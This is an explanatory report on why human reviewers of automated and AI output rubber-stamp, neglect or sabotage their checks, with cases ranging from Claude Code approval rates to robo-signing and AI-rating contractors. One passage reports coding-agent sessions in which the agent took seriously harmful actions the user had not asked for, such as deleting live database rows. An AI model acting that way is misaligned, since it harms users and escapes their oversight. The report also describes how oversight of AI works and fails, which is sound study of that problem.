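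Auditors who skip checks often blame tight time budgets. An audit firm allots hours to each part of an audit, and auditors who go over look slow, but they can usually look efficient by skipping a check. Auditors also skip checks when they think the risk of an error is low, as the economic models predict. This suggests that many would have done the check if they had thought it mattered.

People who admit to having *ever* done something may have done it very rarely. Suppose every auditor skips one check in a thousand, at random. After about 700 checks each, half the auditors will have skipped at least one, and after 3,000, 95% will have. A firm where 95% of auditors admit to premature sign-off could therefore be completing 99.9% of its checks, or only half of them.

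Auditors are an imperfect parallel for people who review AI. They can lose a professional licence for false sign-offs, so reviewers with less to lose might cut corners more often. Auditors also know exactly what they have signed for, whereas a caseworker told to "review" an automated decision may honestly believe that a glance is enough. If the caseworker had to sign for having opened the payslip and compared the income figure, they would know when the signature was false. A list of specific checks would make neglect easier to define and to ask about, though the auditors' answers suggest such a list wouldn't end it.

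### Reviewers who "let it go"

Interviews can reveal causes that questionnaires miss. In May 2026, Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington described the working conditions of expert reviewers in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, based on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. They explain that a colleague with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which the reviewer must then spend hours checking and rewriting. The person who drafted a report used to do about 80% of the work, but now the reviewer does more than 80%.

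A colleague who spends 30 minutes on each report can produce 16 in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who needs four hours for each can check two. The other 14 must wait, or go out with little or no checking.

Reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes have to "let it go". This is hard to classify as either inability or unwillingness, because the reviewer has time to check any one report properly but not all of them, and chooses to approve the rest when refusing to sign would hold everyone up. More motivation wouldn't give the reviewer more time. It might only lead to more refusals, which would at least show managers that reviewers are overloaded.

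Tate and Yang also found burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among these experts. When experts leave, organisations may replace them with junior staff who trust AI output more and sign it off faster. If the most conscientious reviewers burn out first, an organisation could gradually lose its willing reviewers even though no individual becomes less willing. Managers might welcome the faster approvals. One senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang of a goal to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

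Their article is a short commentary that doesn't give the number of people interviewed, compare them with other experts or measure how many errors got through, so the 80% figures are best read as impressions. But it identifies overload as a cause, which the experiments on bonuses and the surveys on sabotage mostly missed.

### How to get more honest answers

People are the best source on their own motives, but their accounts can be wrong. Someone who feared losing their job may say they were worried about security because it sounds better, and a reviewer with automation complacency may not realise that their checking has declined. Self-reports are worse for measuring how often reviewers neglect their work, because those who fear dismissal may deny it, while others may exaggerate it to protest against their employer.

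Randomised response is a survey method that reduces the fear of exposure. Each reviewer privately rolls a die before answering whether they approved any AI output unread in the past month. Those who roll a one must answer "yes", those who roll a six must answer "no", and the rest answer truthfully. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the researcher knows that about a sixth of the participants had to give one. If the true share is π, the expected share of "yes" answers is

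1/6 + (2/3)π.

If 30% answer "yes", then π is 20%. The dice add noise, so in this example the researcher needs about three times as many participants as with a direct question for equal precision. Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (1997) compared the two methods in *A Comparative Examination of Auditor Premature Sign-Offs Using the Direct and the Randomized Response Methods*, so the dice method has already been used on people who sign off checks.

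A list experiment hides individual answers without using dice. Half of the reviewers see four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home this month", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I approved an AI output without reading it". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, an estimated 20% of reviewers have approved something unread. This estimate is noisier than one from the dice method. With 1,000 reviewers and typical variation in the harmless answers, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the method suits large surveys better than a single company's review team.

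Both methods protect people who have something to hide, but they don't fix a vague question. If Writer had used dice, it would still have counted the marketing assistant with the personal chatbot. More honest answers also can't show how much harm the neglect did. A rater who picked the left-hand answer all afternoon can admit it but doesn't know how many of those answers were the worse ones.

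## What the records of working review systems show

Survey respondents can misreport how they work, but a review system logs every click as it happens, and the reviewers are not trying to impress a researcher. However, these logs rarely identify which items contained errors, so an organisation can usually calculate how often reviewers approved items but not what share of the errors they caught.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

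For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97%. If the company counted the same way both times, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Users may have been reading less, or the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands.

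Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for its work, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve permission prompts without thinking, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The difference is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because people often reject a plan when they would prefer a different design, and they have no reason to object to a harmless command. But it does suggest that users will disagree with the agent when they care about the question.

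A reviewer who checks requests carefully and one who barely checks them can both approve 97%. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer catches 8 of them and wrongly refuses 2% of the other 990. A careless reviewer reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Harmful requests caught, out of 10 | 8 | 0.3 on average |
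| Harmless requests refused, out of 990 | about 20 | about 30 |
| Share of refusals that were harmful | 29% | 1% |

The approval rates differ by two requests in 1,000, and chance alone would typically move the careless reviewer's total by about five. An employer could tell the two apart by rechecking their refusals. About 8 of the careful reviewer's 28 refusals would be harmful requests, while the careless reviewer's 30 would usually include none. Rechecking refusals takes far less work than searching 970 approvals for missed errors, although it makes a reviewer who refuses only the most obvious dangers look better than they are. Anthropic has not reported how many of the refused 3% of commands were dangerous.

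Anthropic has reported some of the harm that users' approval did not prevent. A model re-graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, and the figure does not show what share of harmful commands users catch, because there is no count of the ones they refused.

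Many users had stopped answering at least some of the prompts. By August, 62% of users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

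These users don't pretend to review the commands, so they are not quietly declining to cooperate in the sense used so far. The log records that nobody was asked. This is more useful to a company than an approval from someone who didn't read the command, because the company knows it needs another safeguard. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for most users.

### Neglect or a shift of attention

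A developer who stops approving each action may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users who had had around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

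Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This can be a sensible use of attention, because a developer can test the finished code and undo most changes. On Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, though a successful task can still include a dangerous step.

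The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears. Without approval prompts, users can object only by interrupting, so some objections that would have been refusals will become interruptions. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most experienced users in the data are also unusually heavy users. The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

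People's reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that they had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Anthropic's list of five reasons does not include stopping something dangerous, so a developer could steer the agent attentively without considering what damage its commands might do. The technology news site The Decoder also played down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

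Both readings are probably right about some of the behaviour. Users who turn prompts off do so openly, and that can be a good decision when the work is easy to undo. Neglect is a more likely explanation when users leave the prompts on and approve nearly all of them, since most users who thought the prompts worthless could have turned them off. The experiment in which most of 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command is also evidence of neglect, though such neglect need not involve resentment or fear.

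### Officials who rarely overrule the computer

Green (2021) observed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight has become central to efforts to regulate government algorithms. The usual statistic on this oversight is the override rate, the share of cases in which an official departs from the algorithm's answer.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the algorithm added up scores for 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and interview answers, and put 33% of people in the third profile. People in that profile could apply for only a very limited range of help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, point out that people had no right to appeal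 against their profile. Clerks were supposed to make the final decision, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, reported in 2019 that they had questioned fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's results.

Some of the clerks were rubber-stamping. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes many clerks for whom the computer was the ultimate decision-maker. But HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, so a clerk who left it unchanged may have lacked power rather than effort. Other clerks adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person. They could do this during the interview by choosing different answers from a fixed list (one question had 22), and the system would then have recorded a normal result with no override. The low override figure could therefore include clerks who deferred to the computer, clerks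 who could not easily overrule it and clerks who overruled it in secret.

The override rate doesn't reflect the clerks' opinion of the tool either. In an official evaluation, 44% of Polish job-centre staff said it was useless in their daily work, yet almost none of them formally rejected its results. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind the profiling was unconstitutional, and the government stopped the profiling in 2019.

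Two Spanish systems have similarly low override rates. RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or become violent. A 2021 investigation by the newspaper *La Vanguardia* found that staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases. VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer further attacks. In 2022, the auditing organisation Eticas reported that police officers kept its score in about 95% of cases. The rules allowed officers to raise the score but not to lower it, so the 95% may include cases where officers thought the score was too high.

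Eticas published a critical audit of RisCanvi in 2024, and Spain's interior ministry introduced a new version of VioGén in 2025. For both tools, the override rates are hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer when the official decides. Later events don't show whether the official was right, since police protection may be why a woman at high risk came to no harm.

### A denial every 1.2 seconds

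Review times are sometimes too short for the reviewer to have read the case. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for them. When the two did not match, a company doctor could sign the denial without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

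No doctor can assess a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so this log is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than an override rate. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and did not use AI. If each denial followed mechanically from a published list, a doctor might have added little by reviewing or signing it.

The figure shows that the doctors did not examine individual cases, but it does not show that they were unwilling to. The system let them sign denials in batches, and opening every file would have defeated its purpose. This resembles the models in which an employer accepts a signature alone because careful review costs too much. Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

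### Screeners who did overrule wrong scores

Child-welfare workers near Pittsburgh handled a faulty algorithm much better. Hotline staff in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The system labels investigation "mandatory" in the highest-risk cases, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

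The county later found that a technical fault had given some families the wrong score, often because the system had counted part of their history as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the hotline staff's decisions up to December 2017. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the investigated families offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the hotline staff had picked out families who did seem to need help.

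Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the cases that the system labelled mandatory, and 57% of those where the label was wrong. They overrode the label in about a third of cases, even though this required a supervisor's permission, so an approval step does not necessarily make workers follow the system.

The workers may not have noticed the errors in the scores. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they might have reached the same decision by giving the score little attention. But they did not ignore the tool completely. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, up from 58% before. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several.

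De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' access to the original data and their experience making these decisions before the tool existed. The job itself may also have helped, because these workers had to decide what to do about a child, with a score to assist them, whereas a developer at a permission prompt only has to let the agent continue. Someone who has to form an opinion anyway needs little extra motivation to notice when the score doesn't match it.

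A later study of child-welfare hotline screening, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that less experienced workers followed the algorithm's scores more closely than senior workers who had done the job without scores. As the senior workers leave, an agency could lose its ability to correct the algorithm's mistakes, even if its workers stay conscientious.

### Twice as much code, half as many comments

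Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can review before the company adopts them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of adopted pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of these developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

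| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving twice as many without comment. Reviewers are unlikely to have read all this code as closely as before, especially as the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, though some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading.

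These figures can be explained without assuming that reviewers became less willing to do the work. They are consistent with what overloaded experts told Tate and Yang, that they sometimes "let it go". Reviewers also didn't neglect AI-written code in particular. After the company announced its target, AI-written pull requests were as likely as others of similar size to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. But the target was for adopted pull requests, and there was none for review, so a reviewer who asked hard questions slowed progress toward the doubling that management had promised.

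Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change ("reverts") fell slightly. If the company had started merging code that broke its product within days, developers would probably have reverted much more of it. He and colleagues reasonably treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The revert rate could have held steady even if reviewers were catching a smaller share of errors. Suppose that 4% of changes contain a serious defect and reviewers catch 60% of them, so that defects get through in 1.6% of changes. If a better AI model halves the defect rate to 2% while the reviewers' catch rate falls to 20%, defects still get through in 1.6% of changes, and the revert rate stays the same. Automated reviewers could also hide a decline by catching errors that people now miss. Or the human reviewers may never have caught many defects, in which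 case the company lost little when they did less.

Someone also has to notice a defect before reverting the change that caused it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. However, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

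Public software projects show a similar decline in review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with no established role in a project got such work approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. The two findings are compatible if reviewers concentrate on some AI-written changes and approve the rest with little or no review.

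Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-written code and 46% for other code. Because comments on other code also fell sharply, distrust or dislike of AI-written code can explain only a small part of the decline. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that AI models drive. If he is right, skill and motivation may decline together, and it will be hard to tell which declined first.

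### Records that would identify motive

None of these organisations has published the records that would best distinguish unwilling reviewers from overloaded or unskilled ones. The most important is the share of known errors that reviewers catch, which an organisation could measure by planting errors or having experts recheck a random sample of approvals. The others are how review time varies with the difficulty of the case, and how the same reviewers perform before and after a change that affects their motivation but not their skill.

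Average review time can hide whether a reviewer spends longer on hard items. Suppose two reviewers both average 30 seconds per item, and a fifth of the items are hard. One spends 10 seconds on each easy item and 110 on each hard one, while the other spends 30 seconds on everything. The second is probably not reading, or cannot tell which items are hard. Anthropic could make this comparison for Claude Code by measuring how long users take to approve short, familiar commands and long, unusual ones. The organisation must judge difficulty separately, for example by timing a group of experts, because a reviewer's own speed does not show how hard an item was.

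Comparing reviewers' work before and after a pay cut or layoff notice tests motive more directly. Suppose a team catches 160 of 200 known errors in the month before a layoff notice and 130 of 200 in the month after, while a similar team that received no notice stays at about 160. So large a drop would rarely happen by chance, and lack of skill could not explain it, because people don't lose their expertise that quickly.

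| Likely explanation | Time on hard items | Catch rate on known errors | After a layoff notice, with the same workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Long | Low for hard errors | Little change |
| Overload | Shorter when the queue is long | Falls as the queue grows | Little change |
| Disengagement | Much the same as on easy items | Low even for easy errors | May fall further |
| Sabotage to protect a job | May look normal | May fall only for errors that seem real, not for planted ones | Errors let through, or good outputs refused, increase suddenly |

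These patterns are predictions, and real reviewers will often fit more than one row. A frightened reviewer may lose concentration without meaning any harm, or may work harder to try to keep the job. The organisation should compare the same people over time, because the best reviewers may leave first and lower the team's average. It should also look at the weeks between the notice and the first departures, because after that the remaining reviewers have more work and overload could again explain a fall in the catch rate.

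## Case reports of review that existed only on paper

Organisations seldom publish records that would reveal a reviewer's motives, but investigators can sometimes get them. A government agency, for example, can demand camera footage, phone records, internal emails and sworn testimony. Investigations usually start after a death, a tip-off or a lawsuit, so they can show that a kind of neglect happens but not how often. Several of the best-documented cases involve no AI, only people whose job was to watch a machine or check a document.

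### The Uber crash in Tempe

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash had to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands and foot hovering over the wheel and brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. The last task was vital because Uber's system applied emergency braking only if it could prevent a crash without braking too sharply, and otherwise relied on her to intervene.

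She had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, her account streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, its cameras and a simulation by Volvo, which built the car:

| Seconds before impact | What happened or could have happened |
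|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 2.5 | Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded, but Uber's system had switched it off |
| About 2 | Last chance for a driver to stop in time by braking fully |
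| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic brakes, also off, would have engaged |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer away |

The driver was able to do the job. The NTSB ruled out tiredness, intoxication and inexperience, and found that nothing had blocked her view. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, but also called an earlier 26.5-second look at the phone "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Both may be right. After 73 trips, a television show may have seemed harmless, but she chose to play it even though Uber banned phone use at the wheel. She later told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the video and the tablet's data contradict her account.

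Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that she resented Uber or feared for her job. Uber had never reprimanded her, and had rewarded her for good performance in the last quarter of 2017, citing her professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched a video of her driving before the crash.

Uber had cameras in its cars, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Phone use was probably more common than that, but it is unclear by how much because most checks followed complaints.

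About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber decided that a new tablet made this easy enough for the driver to do alone, and the smaller crews let it run more cars. According to the NTSB, the change gave the driver more to do and took away someone who could spot hazards and remind her of her duties.

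When Uber resumed road tests nine months after the crash, it put the second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and reports to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes make neglect harder to hide. Uber also left Volvo's automatic brakes on, which protects pedestrians even when the driver isn't trying. In Volvo's simulation, those brakes alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path.

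### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. People hold the operator responsible even though the operator had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation. It can happen by accident or by design.

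The Tempe crash partly fits this description. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of drivers as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Arizona prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and finds it inexplicable that the NTSB still named her as the cause.

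Green's objection would be stronger if the driver had been daydreaming instead of watching a show. She had working brakes and enough time to use them, so she had more control than Elish's idea implies. But only Uber could have kept a second person in the car or left Volvo's automatic braking system on, so blaming the driver doesn't excuse the company.

Elish's idea also suggests why an employer might tolerate rubber-stamping. An employer that mainly wants someone to blame needs a name on each approval, and gains little by checking whether the reviewer read anything. Reviewers who realise this might reject everything doubtful to protect themselves, or they might stop trying if they expect to be blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

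### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Adding a second overseer helps only if that person doesn't withhold effort too. On 24 March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received information that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down the one reactor still running. The NRC's notice to other plants, *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987), said that staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or been otherwise inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. It also said that higher-level managers either knew and condoned this or should have known.

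Falling asleep at four in the morning can be a failure of self-control, in Sterz and colleagues' sense, rather than a decision to neglect the job. But the operators also neglected the job by choice. They played video games, read material unrelated to their work and sometimes left the control room area unattended, as the NRC recorded in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). People don't usually sleep at work for months in front of their colleagues unless the colleagues accept it. Having several licensed operators watch the same controls gave little protection once supervisors shared the habit.

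This time the company took more of the blame than the operators. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million for the company, the largest in its history, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The individual fines totaled at most $33,000, though they were the first the NRC had ever imposed on operators.

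The plant stayed shut for two years. By March 1989, Philadelphia Electric had replaced managers from shift level up to the chief executive, hired about half of the new ones from outside, and begun promoting people for performance instead of seniority. It also planned a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1989). The rotation and chairs would help operators who couldn't stay awake, and the new managers and promotion rules would help with operators who didn't try. Because the company took all these steps at once, we can't tell from this case which problem was larger.

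GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* also reports that, after the shutdown, the NRC permitted inspections of plants without advance notice. Operators who know when to expect an inspector can easily stay awake for the visit.

### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody read

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. A bank employee often signs an affidavit for the court, swearing to know personally that the details of the loan are correct. In 2010, the largest mortgage companies faced allegations of "robo-signing", or signing these affidavits without checking them.

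For *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), the US housing department's inspector general interviewed 22 people who signed documents at the bank. Some admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, or one every 48 seconds over eight hours without a break. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. This is a clear case of minimal effort, since a wrong name was probably the only mistake that would have been traced to them.

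The signers had little ability to do more. Wells Fargo gave some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation", a job whose only duty was signing, and trained none of them until the investigation began. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. But several staff told investigators that they were uneasy about swearing to facts they hadn't checked, and signers had warned upper management that they could not handle the workload.

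Management responded in a March 2008 email by cutting processing time from 5–7 days to 1–2 and telling signers to return each morning's affidavits by noon. It encouraged them to set aside 30 minutes a day for this. Signers often had more than 100 affidavits, which would leave less than 18 seconds for each.

A mid-level manager and her staff then began to read and verify every affidavit before signing it. They planned to continue for two weeks to show how many people the work needed. Within days the backlog grew so large that upper management noticed and ordered her to go back to signing without reading. Her staff had started checking once she let them, with no change in their skills or pay, so the main obstacle was the employer's demand for speed, not the signers' unwillingness. The economic models predict this outcome for a company that wants a signature but won't pay for review.

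Court cases exposed robo-signing when internal checks had not. The inspector general's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) describes sworn testimony from a team leader at another lender, Ally. He said in December 2009 and June 2010 that he signed 400 affidavits a day without verifying them, and up to 10,000 a month. In February 2012, federal and state authorities announced a $25 billion settlement with five mortgage companies. The settlement requires signers to review the evidence themselves and employers to train them.

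Most of the unread affidavits may have been substantially right. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined about 2,800 files from 14 companies and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. They also found a few foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. Skipping the check usually made no difference, but in the rare cases it was meant to catch, a family could lose its home as a result. The regulators had too few files to estimate how many such cases there were nationally.

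### Raters who used AI to rate AI

People hired to improve an AI model are paid for their own judgment, but they can now easily use AI instead. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for doing this. The contractors read users' conversations with ChatGPT and rate and criticise the answers, and they are not allowed to use AI for this work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught.

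Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. That sounds like disengagement, and nothing in the account suggests a wish to harm the model. The AI-written feedback may have been good, but it wasn't the independent human opinion that OpenAI was paying for. If a model has a blind spot, an AI that helps to grade it may well have the same one.

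OpenAI's suppliers use a second layer of people to catch raters who use AI to do their work. According to an internal document, these checkers should look at the overall pattern of someone's work and should not tell raters what gave them away, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. The checkers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which the document describes as unreliable, or any other AI. The method probably catches careless cheats best, because a rater who rewrites the AI's answer and waits ten minutes before submitting it would show few of these signs.

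The dismissals look different beside the conditions that other US data workers describe. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 interviews:

| Possible reason for poor ratings | What the workers reported |
|---|---|
| Too little time | More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately |
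| Too little training | 87% regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training |
| Resentment | Median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% received pay for time spent waiting for tasks |
| Fear of replacement | 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% to replace other people's |

If these answers are typical, many raters have several reasons to cut corners. Their bad ratings could come from haste, ignorance, anger or fear, and dismissing a rater leaves all four causes in place for the next one. However, the union campaigns for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The respondents are also not necessarily the people Cox interviewed, two of whom worked for Mercor. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of over $130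 each, so low pay may be less of a reason to cut corners there.

### One admitted saboteur

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had helped train models for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage. This person felt guilty at first about doing such work, but now either pays "zero attention to the results" and picks at random, or deliberately picks the worst answer. The contractor doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

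A rough calculation supports that doubt. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If 5% of raters choose at random instead, the share of correct ratings falls from 80% to 78.5%. If that 5% try to pick the worse answer, and can identify it as well as honest raters can, the share falls to 77%. When several people rate each pair of answers, the majority verdict will hardly change.

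Choosing the worst answer is also easier to detect than choosing at random. If raters make their mistakes independently, two honest ones will agree on 68% of pairs. Someone choosing at random will agree with an honest colleague half the time, and a consistent saboteur will agree only 32% of the time. A company that noticed this pattern could reverse the saboteur's ratings and use them, whereas random ratings contain no information. But the company can see the pattern only if it gives the same pairs to several people. A specialist who is the only one rating some subject could do more damage and would be much harder to catch.

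This anonymous account is the only one of these cases in which a reviewer admits trying to make an AI system worse. Surveys in which many employees confess to "sabotage" mostly count other behaviour. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) describes workers who keep their knowledge from colleagues because they fear employers will use it to train AI, but withholding knowledge is very different from giving false feedback.

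Deliberate sabotage of AI review may be rare, or it may only be hard to document. Investigators could count the hundreds of signatures that robo-signers left each day, but a rater who picks the worse answer one time in five leaves no comparable evidence.

### Police and courts that resist their tools

Resentment and fear are easier to find in ethnographies, in which researchers spend long periods observing people at work. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Brayne and Christin compared a police force and criminal courts that had adopted predictive algorithms, and found similar resistance in both. Police officers and legal professionals feared that the tools would make their skills less necessary and let managers watch them more closely.

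They resisted in two ways. One was foot-dragging, which resembles minimal effort and involves using the tool as slowly and as little as possible. The other was data obfuscation, a kind of sabotage that involves manipulating the data in a system until it is useless. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools shift people's discretion into less visible parts of the organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account, rather than removing it. The Polish job-centre clerks who changed an unemployed person's profile by choosing different interview answers did something similar.

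Overseers who ignore a tool may be indifferent to it rather than resisting it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a tool that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend. Courts were supposed to consult it when sentencing from July 2020 onward. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Pruss found that neither distrust of algorithms nor fear of automation could explain this. Even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked the tool.

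Judges ignored the tool partly because of what it showed them. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed its most controversial features. The final version showed judges only whether to seek "Additional Information" about a defendant, usually a report from the probation department, and it displayed the same words for people at low risk and people at high risk. Counties also had their own habits for ordering such reports, and many judges had learned little about the tool. Bonuses or warnings would not have fixed this, because the judges didn't lack motivation. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and those who did probably knew more about such tools than most, so other judges may have ignored it for even simpler reasons.

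### When resistance is justified

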